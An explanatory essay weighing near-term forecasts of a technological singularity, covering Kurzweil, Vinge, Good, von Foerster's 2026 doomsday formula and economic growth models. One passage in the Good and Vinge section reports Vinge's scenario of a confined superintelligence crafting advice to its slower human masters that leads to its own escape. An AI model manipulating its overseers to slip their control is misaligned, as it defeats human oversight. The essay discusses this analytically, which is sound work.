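# Arguments for and against near-term forecasts of a technological singularity

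## What a forecast of the singularity claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, led by machine intelligence, advances so fast that it changes human life irreversibly. Most versions of the idea depend on superintelligence, meaning a machine or other mind far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In some versions, people also stop ageing, merge with their machines or leave their biological bodies. Forecasters have been proposing dates for these changes since the 1960s. A near-term forecast places the singularity, or a step required for it, within the expected lifetime of adults alive at the time of the forecast.

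The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay on his friend, recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's paraphrase does not mention thinking machines, a growth curve or a date. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the idea in a January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, which his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives as his first attempt at it in print. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought superhuman minds were essential to the singularity, and that without them the world would just get "a glut of technical riches, never properly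 absorbed".

### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 people were using "singularity" to mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted these meanings into three schools on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the use of "singularity" to mean steadily accelerating change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) held that technology grows exponentially. A quantity such as computing power multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time, and when one method of building computers reaches its limits, another replaces it. On this view, the singularity is the period when the curve becomes almost vertical. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the growth rates stay finite and that the change looks like a rupture only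 from the limited viewpoint of present-day humans. The strong version of this view adds that the curves are smooth enough for a forecaster to predict when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a horizon past which we cannot predict events. Once technology creates minds greater than ours, he wrote, "our models must be discarded", and he compared the gap between us and what follows to the gap between humans and the lower animals. Yudkowsky explains the strong version of this claim with chess. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to know where it will move, so on this view nobody short of a superintelligence can say anything about a world with superintelligences in it. This argument goes too far, because a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Vinge did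 not keep to the strong version either. The same paper discusses human extinction, and human-like minds doing menial work inside larger ones, though he admitted that he had only analogies to go on. Kurzweil is more confident and says he has found it difficult, although not impossible, to see past the horizon.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and he called the resulting self-reinforcing process an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, who belongs to this school, says the strong version requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, much as each fission in a growing nuclear chain reaction sets off more than one other. If the average is 0.9, one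 improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, before the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the process keeps growing until it meets a physical limit.

The three core claims are compatible: change has sped up, smarter minds would make the future stranger, and smarter minds would presumably be good at making still smarter ones. The strong claims, as Yudkowsky pointed out, tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This assumes that prediction still works after superintelligence, which contradicts the strong horizon claim. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after much faster machines have replaced human brains as the designers, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

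Kurzweil answered the second charge by writing that machines redesigning themselves faster and faster are exactly what his formula predicts. Humans would eventually become too slow to keep the curve going, and machines would take over the work. This makes the two ideas compatible only if the machines take over on schedule and speed up progress by about as much as the old curve requires. A trend measured while humans did all the designing cannot show that this will happen.

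So two forecasters can give the same date for "the singularity" and mean different events. A forecaster can also mix the meanings in a single speech. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) titled the speech "Inside the Event Horizon", which is Vinge's image, but explained that he wanted the audience to expect rapid change, which is closer to Kurzweil's meaning.

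### The links in a forecast

Most near-term forecasts start from something people can measure and end somewhere nobody has been. Laid out in full, the argument runs through six links:

1. A measured trend, such as the amount of computing power that a dollar buys.
2. The continuation of that trend to some future date.
3. Machines that match people at intellectual work.
4. Machines that outdo people, perhaps by way of an intelligence explosion.
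5. New powers over matter and biology, such as building objects atom by atom or reversing ageing.
6. A change in human beings themselves, for instance through computers inside their brains.

Kurzweil's 2005 book lists the full sequence of predictions. Kurzweil claims that the power of information technology doubles about every year. He predicts that supercomputers will have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers by 2020, with good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expects computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. After that, he expects machines to improve their own designs and use nanotechnology to manipulate matter at the molecular scale, and billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, to extend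 human intelligence from there.

A forecast of the singularity depends on a chain of claims, and each claim needs its own evidence. The price record of the past century is excellent evidence that computing got cheaper, but weaker evidence that it will keep getting cheaper over the next twenty years. It has very little bearing on whether a robot can work inside a capillary.

A trend in AI progress can be real and well measured without showing what point on it corresponds to a machine that matches people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted to know when AI would be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Its model relied on "time horizons" measured by the evaluator METR, which track the length of coding tasks AI can handle by how long a person would need to do them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,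 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to such an AI, or whether any finite one does. They chose two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI companies. These may well be better, but forecasters still have to decide what value of each would mean that AI has caught up with people.

Machines that outdo people would also not immediately bring new powers over matter. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only the training of new models, while chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. An explosion in software alone could therefore go a long way before the physical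 world changed much. New physical technologies might take even longer than chip production, since people already know how to make chips.

The links can occur in a different order from the list. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close interfaces between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building pure AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. On that route, the change in human beings comes first and produces the superhuman minds. A forecast based on it can skip some links but requires neural engineering early, before any superintelligence exists to help.

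When a forecast requires every step in a chain, the probabilities of the steps multiply. If each of the five steps after the measured trend has an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance. At 90 per cent per step, the figure is about 59 per cent. Some recent forecasts have an advantage because they require fewer steps. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their forecast does not depend on the development of nanobots.

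Other forecasters have attached their dates to different links. The earliest forecast, made in 1960 by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, extrapolated the growth of world population and did not deal with machines. Good and Vinge dated the arrival of minds that surpass ours. Kurzweil has dated nearly every link. His two best-known dates, quoted in Futurism, are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. According to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting-trade site, he said in a 2024 TED talk that he expected nanobots to connect human brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

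| Author | Year made | Event forecast | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | Formula for world population reaches infinity | 13 November 2026 |
| Good | 1965 | A machine that outdoes humans at all intellectual work | Before 2001, "more probable than not" |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s |
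| Kurzweil | 2005 | Nanotechnology devices that can make almost any physical product | 2020s |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |
| Kurzweil, in NAB Amplify | 2024 | Nanobots that connect brains to the cloud | 2030s |
| Clark | October 2026 | Early stages of the singularity | Already under way |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |

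### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

How a measured trend continues depends on the shape of its curve, and three shapes matter. In exponential growth, the percentage rate is constant, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the size of the thing growing, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth starts out much like exponential growth, but its percentage rate falls as it nears a ceiling, producing an S-shaped curve.

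If *x* is the quantity and *t* is time, exponential growth follows d*x*/d*t* = *rx*, hyperbolic growth follows d*x*/d*t* = *x*²/*C*, and logistic growth follows d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling and *r* and *C* are constants. The invented numbers below follow one curve of each kind, all starting at 100.

| Year | Exponential (5% a year) | Hyperbolic (infinite in year 26) | Logistic (ceiling of 300) |
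|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 128 | 124 | 131 |
| 10 | 163 | 163 | 163 |
| 15 | 208 | 236 | 195 |
| 20 | 265 | 433 | 222 |
| 25 | 339 | 2,600 | 244 |
| 50 | 1,147 | no meaningful value | 292 |

Ten years of data with a measurement error of a few per cent would not be enough to tell which column growth was following. Fifteen years later, the columns differ by a factor of ten. The hyperbolic column reaches infinity in 26 years because its first doubling takes 13 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

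A ceiling is particularly hard to detect while the growing quantity is still far below it. The logistic formula differs from the exponential one only by the factor 1 − *x*/*K*, which is very nearly 1 while *x* is tiny compared with the ceiling *K*. If the ceiling were 30,000 instead of 300, it would slow growth at the start by a third of one per cent, too little to notice in almost any real data. A ceiling is easier to detect with a record that spans many doublings, or with independent knowledge of what drives the growth and what could stop it.

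Kurzweil argues that people expect too little of the future because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. It does, but it also looks like a short piece of the other two curves, so anyone who extrapolates from it, including Kurzweil, could be choosing the wrong curve. Lifland and colleagues reported in August 2026 that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons should grow faster than exponentially as computing power and algorithms improve, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

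Kurzweil accepts that each method of computing eventually reaches its limits, and he expected the shrinking of transistors to do so by 2019. He argues that exponential growth comes from the whole succession of methods, with each taking over from the one before. A flattening curve for one method therefore doesn't settle whether he is right. One can nearly always wait for the next method, which makes the theory hard to test.

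How a forecaster gets a date from a curve also depends on the curve's shape. An exponential has no point at which growth turns explosive, although Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve". The exponential column above grows by 28 per cent in every five-year step, and rescaling the vertical axis of a graph moves the apparent bend. To get a date, the forecaster has to choose a level that counts as the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's reasoning, Kurzweil chose the mid-2040s because the computing capacity built each year would by then be a billion times more powerful than all present human intelligence. He rejected the early 2030s because the gain would still be too small. Another author could choose a different level and get a date in a different decade. A hyperbolic curve gives a date without such a choice, because its formula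 divides by zero at a specific moment, and this is how von Foerster and his colleagues could name a particular day.

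## Von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026 and growth curves that reach infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science* in November 1960. They fitted a formula to nearly two thousand years of world population, and the formula reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The forecast assumes a feedback in which growth makes further growth faster. Most economic arguments for a singularity, including the current ones about AI, use the same feedback.

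### The formula and its data

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they communicate. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might protect and feed its members better, in which case the growth rate would rise with population size.

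They wrote the growth rate as *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the population and *a*₀ and *k* are constants to be estimated. The number of people added per year is the growth rate times *N*, so d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*). The solution is *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, where *t* is the date, *K* is another constant and *t*₀ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. If *k* is 1, this is ordinary hyperbolic growth.

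A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after they had thrown out those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

with a typical gap of about 7 per cent between formula and data. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a flourish. The decimal does land in mid-November, and 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, as UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni publication, points out in calling the formula tongue-in-cheek.

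Under this formula, the growth rate at any moment is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The table compares the formula's population and growth rate with UN Population Division estimates, as listed in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| 1 January | Formula (billions) | UN (billions) | Formula's growth rate | UN growth rate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.99 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
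| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.41 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.27 | 114% | 0.8% |

### How the fit failed

The formula's figures in the population column are fairly close until 2000, when the formula is only 12 per cent too high, but growth rates departed from it much earlier. A hyperbola needs a growth rate that never stops rising, and world population growth peaked at 2.28 per cent in 1963, three years after the paper came out.

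For three decades, the population totals hid the fact that the formula's mechanism had stopped working. In 1963 the formula required growth of only about 1.6 per cent, and the real population was growing faster than that. Actual growth dropped below the required rate around 1975, but the population's lead over the forecast lasted until about 1994. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, checked the forecast at 1994, halfway to doomsday, and found the population still ahead of schedule.

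The mechanism required every gain in technology to increase the population. This was roughly true for most of history, because extra food kept more children alive. In the twentieth century, technology kept improving, but richer and better-educated families chose to have fewer children, so the gains raised income per person instead. The UN projects that population growth will fall to 0.5 per cent a year by 2046 and that the population will shrink from 2084, after peaking at about 10.3 billion.

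Von Foerster and colleagues used their doomsday date to argue for population control. The paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", a condition missing from the headline of Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". They also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began by any astronomer's estimate. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by keeping families to a little over two children, and listed heavy taxes on larger families among existing proposals.

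If a warning is meant to change people's behaviour and the behaviour changes, the warning has not simply failed. But the paper was also partly serious. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they expected technology to keep feeding everybody for at least three more generations. The second claim has held up well so far. World population has grown 2.8-fold since 1960 without the general starvation that pessimists of the time expected.

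### The same curve in economic history

Economists have a reason to take the feedback seriously even though the population forecast failed. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population has more people to think of improvements and more people who benefit from each one. As long as better technology also supports a larger population, growth accelerates. Michael Kremer tested this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and found that over most of human history, the population grew faster when it was larger.

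David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to total economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In a fixed curve like von Foerster's, every departure from the curve counts as noise. In Roodman's model, shocks have lasting effects, so a plague or an invention could push the economy onto a different path for centuries. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, then simulated many futures. The median date at which simulated output reached infinity was 2047.

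Nobody, including Roodman, thinks output can be infinite. He took the result as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable and that something missing from the model, such as limited natural resources, would have to change its course. The data for early dates such as 5000 BCE are very rough, because nobody measured the world economy then. Growth in recent decades was also slower than the model predicted.

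That last problem is easier to see with the simplest hyperbola, in which the growth rate is one divided by the years remaining until the singularity. In the 1960s the world economy grew by about 5 per cent a year, which would have left 20 years and put the singularity in the 1980s. Growth of 3 per cent a year leaves 33 years. If growth stays at 3 per cent, the predicted date moves back by one year every year.

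In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson divided the same history into separate periods of exponential growth in world output: hunting, then farming, then industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and increased by a factor of a few hundred before the next period began. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another such period could begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. At 3 per cent growth the economy doubles in about 23 years, and a hundredfold speed-up would cut that to about 12 weeks.

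Hanson's reading fits the past sixty years better because it predicts steady growth in the middle of a mode. That prediction also makes it harder to test. The pattern consists of two transitions, too few to support a reliable estimate of the date or size of a third.

### AI as extra workers and researchers

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) argues that economic gains once produced more inventors by increasing the population. When population growth slowed, this process slowed too, and industrial machinery did not make up for it. AI might, since it could turn money into researchers directly. The introduction to the SSC Podcast (2019) version calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

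In a standard growth model, capital such as machines and buildings has a weight of about one third, and labour has the rest. If a country doubles its machines and keeps the same workforce, output rises by about 26 per cent. The next doubling costs twice as much and brings another 26 per cent, so investment alone runs into diminishing returns. If AI systems and robots could do everything that workers do, investment could double the machines and the workforce together. Output would then double as well, and the extra output would pay for the next round. Any improvement in technology would make each round faster than the last. If the number of AI researchers also grew with output, so would the rate of improvement, and growth would again be hyperbolic.

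So the argument depends on AI that can replace people almost everywhere. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti studied how much growth would come from AI that can replace people in most places, using a model calibrated to decades of American automation. Growth accelerates in their model, but slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060.

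The reason is what they call weak links. When tasks depend on one another, the slowest one limits how fast the whole job gets done. Suppose a job has ten tasks that take equally long, and a machine learns to do nine of them instantly. The job now takes a tenth of the time. Making the machine a thousand times better at those nine tasks saves no more time, because a person still has to do the tenth.

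This is a good argument against anyone who predicts explosive growth directly from a chart of AI capabilities. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to take over the tenth task too, since that would remove the ceiling on growth. The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE (2025) in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks and the extra output funds more investment. With its standard settings, growth rises far above any recorded rate even before all tasks are automated. Much of the difference between the two models comes from how quickly the remaining tasks are automated and how much they slow the rest of the economy until then. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on a period when machines replaced people gradually. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, that period is a poor guide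 to the pace, unless factories, permits and clinical trials still take years.

### The evidence of slow growth

Robert Gordon thinks the exceptional period is behind us. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he examined total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. In the United States it grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994. It picked up to 1.03 per cent in the decade of the internet boom, then dropped to 0.40 per cent from 2004 to 2014. Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water changed nearly every part of life, and that a country can make such changes only once. In his account, computers transformed a narrower range of activities, mainly communication, entertainment and the handling of information.

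Gordon's figures are strong evidence against the idea that rapid growth in computing produces similarly rapid growth in the whole economy, since transistor counts multiplied many thousandfold during the decades in which productivity growth slowed. His case against a future acceleration is weaker. It assumes that the next general technology will resemble the computers of 1970 to 2014, which needed a person to operate them. Also, someone who accepts Hanson's theory that growth rises in steps would expect a quiet period before a jump.

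In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, asked what the data would look like if a singularity were approaching. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information and computing can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour. If they substitute easily, cheaper computing takes over a growing share of the economy and raises overall growth. Otherwise, growth is limited by whatever improves slowly.

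Good substitution should have measurable effects well before a singularity. Productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise, and the stock of capital should grow faster than output. Nordhaus tested for several such signs, and most of the tests were negative. C C (2018), in *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon*, reposted a summary noting that automation on the way to a singularity should have raised productivity, which had instead been weak for a long time. A few signs, including capital's share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that the threshold was still many decades away.

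These tests are better than those most singularity forecasts get, because they could have produced the opposite result. But they assume that the change builds gradually and shows up in national accounts, and they rest mostly on data from before language models were very useful.

American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may be responsible for some of the improvement. But output per hour also grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, and then growth slowed. Two good years are well within the range of ordinary exponential growth.

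### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin approaches the question through demand. In October 2026 he reposted a review of Kurzweil's book that he had written 21 years before, under the title *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). The repost's subtitle puts superhuman AI, "like fusion power", 20 years away. He reposted the review again at the end of November, with a new introduction about the AI boom. The core of the argument first appeared on the blog Crooked Timber, where Quiggin signs as John Q. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005) set it out in September 2005, and *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) expanded it a week later.

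Quiggin accepted that computing would keep getting cheaper and described two possible outcomes. People might do much the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would shrink to a negligible share of spending and the rest of the economy would carry on at its own pace. Or digital methods might spread into one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and each activity would then start to improve as fast as computers do.

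The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of computing falls to a tenth and the elasticity is *e*, people buy 10^*e* times as much and their spending changes by a factor of 10^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity | Computing bought after a tenfold price cut | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls by 68% |
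| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as much | Rises by 58% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | Rises tenfold |

An economy's overall growth rate changes when the share of spending on a fast-improving sector changes. In a hypothetical economy, computing makes up 5 per cent of output and improves by 41 per cent a year, doubling every two years, while everything else improves by 1 per cent. Overall growth is about 3 per cent. If computing's share falls to 1 per cent, growth falls to 1.4 per cent. If its share rises to half, growth rises to 21 per cent. Growth stays at the familiar 3 per cent only if the share stays constant, which requires an elasticity very close to 1. Economists call this dependence on one exact value a knife-edge, and it usually makes them suspicious of a result.

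Quiggin was suspicious too, but offered a reason why the elasticity might really be close to 1. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement in quality requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing is worth the same extra amount to its users. The value of one more unit is then inversely proportional to the number of units they already have, so their total spending stays the same whatever the price. If most problems are like weather forecasting, an economy's elasticity could stay close to 1 for a long time.

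In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be a bit above 1. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but did not rule out a period of unprecedented growth. Quiggin's November post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), applies the same choice to AI. Either superintelligent agents take over the economy, or AI transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, leaves others largely unchanged, and most of the money invested in giant data centres is lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" for now, but said that no one can tell for sure.

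His evidence was a chart of spending on tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies bill their customers, in Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026). The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI models. Kedrosky wrote that spending was flat and that the elasticity was falling ever closer to zero. Spending was flat in the latest weeks, but that doesn't imply an elasticity near zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that cheaper tokens led to no extra use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that customers used 39 per cent more tokens in the latest four-week comparison while their spending hardly changed, which means an elasticity of about 1. The published measure for the fourth quarter was 1.2, down from 5.5 in the second.

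Over longer periods, spending has clearly risen. Between early January and mid-November 2026, OpenRouter's customers increased their token use 44-fold and their spending 7.6-fold. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, found that token use had risen 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold among business customers of the payments company Ramp. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023. By contrast, Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, describes volumes as rising about as fast as prices fall, which would leave revenue unchanged.

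All of these figures make demand look more elastic than it is if the whole increase in token use is attributed to lower prices. Over the same months the models got much better and many firms started using them, so token use would have gone up even at constant prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found demand inelastic overall, with many users willing to pay more for a better model, although some very cheap models did attract far more use.

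The elasticity can also change, which limits what we can infer about a singularity from the token data. If a model can replace an accountant rather than just help one, a firm can pay for it out of the accountant's salary instead of the software budget. Wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries, so demand could look saturated until AI becomes good enough for the next large group of jobs. Flat spending would still matter to the near-term forecasts, because AI companies pay for bigger training runs with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue to grow.

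## Good and Vinge on machines that design better machines

Von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated a curve to get their date, whereas I. J. Good argued from a definition, so the strength of his argument doesn't depend on trends in the price of computing. Vernor Vinge adopted Good's argument 28 years later and added a date, which he extrapolated from a curve.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument has four steps:

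1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine can do the same for its successor, so machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step is sounder than it may look. People designed the first machine, so it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. A better designer should be able to design a better one, unless no better design exists. The fourth step is weaker, because it doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If each improvement is smaller than the last, they might not add up to much.

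Good's contemporaries doubted the first step. B. V. Bowden remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He didn't explain the figure, but *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had already described the idea behind it. It said that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. If ordinary and brilliant people really are that close in intelligence, machines should pass quickly from one level to the other.

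Chess is a counterexample. A program could compete with amateur tournament players in 1967, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until Deep Blue did thirty years later.

Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He described his conclusions as mainly his own opinions, and he did not calculate the date from any trend. In the 1962 essay he had guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". He also considered a ceiling on machine intelligence, though he bet against it. Under such a ceiling, machines might excel at retrieving information and translating languages but write only uninspired poetry, and an explosion in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses.

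Both dates passed without such a machine. This counts against Good's timing, but steps 2 to 4 do not depend on when the first machine arrives. His description of the machine has proved more accurate than his dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network, trained by positive and negative reinforcement and fluent in ordinary language, although he also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons.

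Good said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom someone had valued at 100 billion pounds. He added that the figure might be negative.

### Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vinge quoted Good's argument in 1993 but rejected the hope that such a machine would be docile. He wrote that it would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to think of advice that would also lead to freedom. Vinge also expected that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make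 it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. For the same reason, he thought laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

Vinge based his date on computer hardware, which had improved along a very steady curve for decades. All his routes to superhuman intelligence except the biological one depend largely on better computers. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years predicting that success was thirty years away, so Vinge gave calendar years and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

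Many specialists then expected computers to become as powerful as the brain in roughly the same window. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap takes 20 years and closing the second takes 66, so uncertainty about how much computing a neuron does could move the date by almost half a century.

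Vinge expected the software to involve many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Hardware trends therefore give a rough earliest date, and the latest date depends on how long the false starts last. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, went further. He considered software the biggest bottleneck and thought extrapolating hardware was not a good guide to when human-level AI would come. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Sixteen years later, AI systems outdo the average person at many intellectual tasks, so Vinge's timing looks more accurate than Chalmers's more cautious forecast.

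Vinge's forecast window for the singularity runs to the end of 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by it when friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, which is within that window. Such an AI would be enough for Good's second and third steps, which require only superhuman design ability. It might not be enough for Vinge's singularity, because by 2010 he was describing creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

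### Enhanced people

Vinge thought people could also become superhuman with the help of machines, and that this was already happening mostly unnoticed. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to see how much a person could add to a program.

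When chess players teamed up with programs, a good team could for some years beat a program playing alone, but the programs eventually became so strong that the human partner added almost nothing. This fits Good's expectation better than Vinge's. Good thought people and machines working closely together would produce the best intellectual work only until an ultraintelligent machine existed.

Vinge's more ambitious proposals involved wiring computers into the nervous system. He thought a link of 100 bits per second could greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require a huge web of precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how the visual system is organised. He considered it vastly harder to add a link alongside the brain's existing senses than to replace one of them, and he suggested experiments on animal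 embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

Moore's law gives little reason to expect enhanced human intelligence by 2030. Cheaper chips help to process signals from a brain, but they do not help a surgeon decide where to put the electrodes. Vinge's date is therefore much better supported for superhuman computers than for enhanced people, even though he thought enhancement was probably easier. He had hoped enhancement would also be safer, but concluded that he could not be sure, because humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition and a machine designed from scratch might be kinder.

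### What Vinge expected if no singularity happened

In the 1993 essay, Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity failed to arrive. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than people assumed, or if machine minds were impossible, engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of their designs, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) contrasted this kind of levelling-off with the singularity, which requires exponential growth only until it produces our successors.

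Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, mainly because the chips got too hot. Chipmakers responded by running many processors side by side, and neural networks turned out to suit this very well. Good had predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel".

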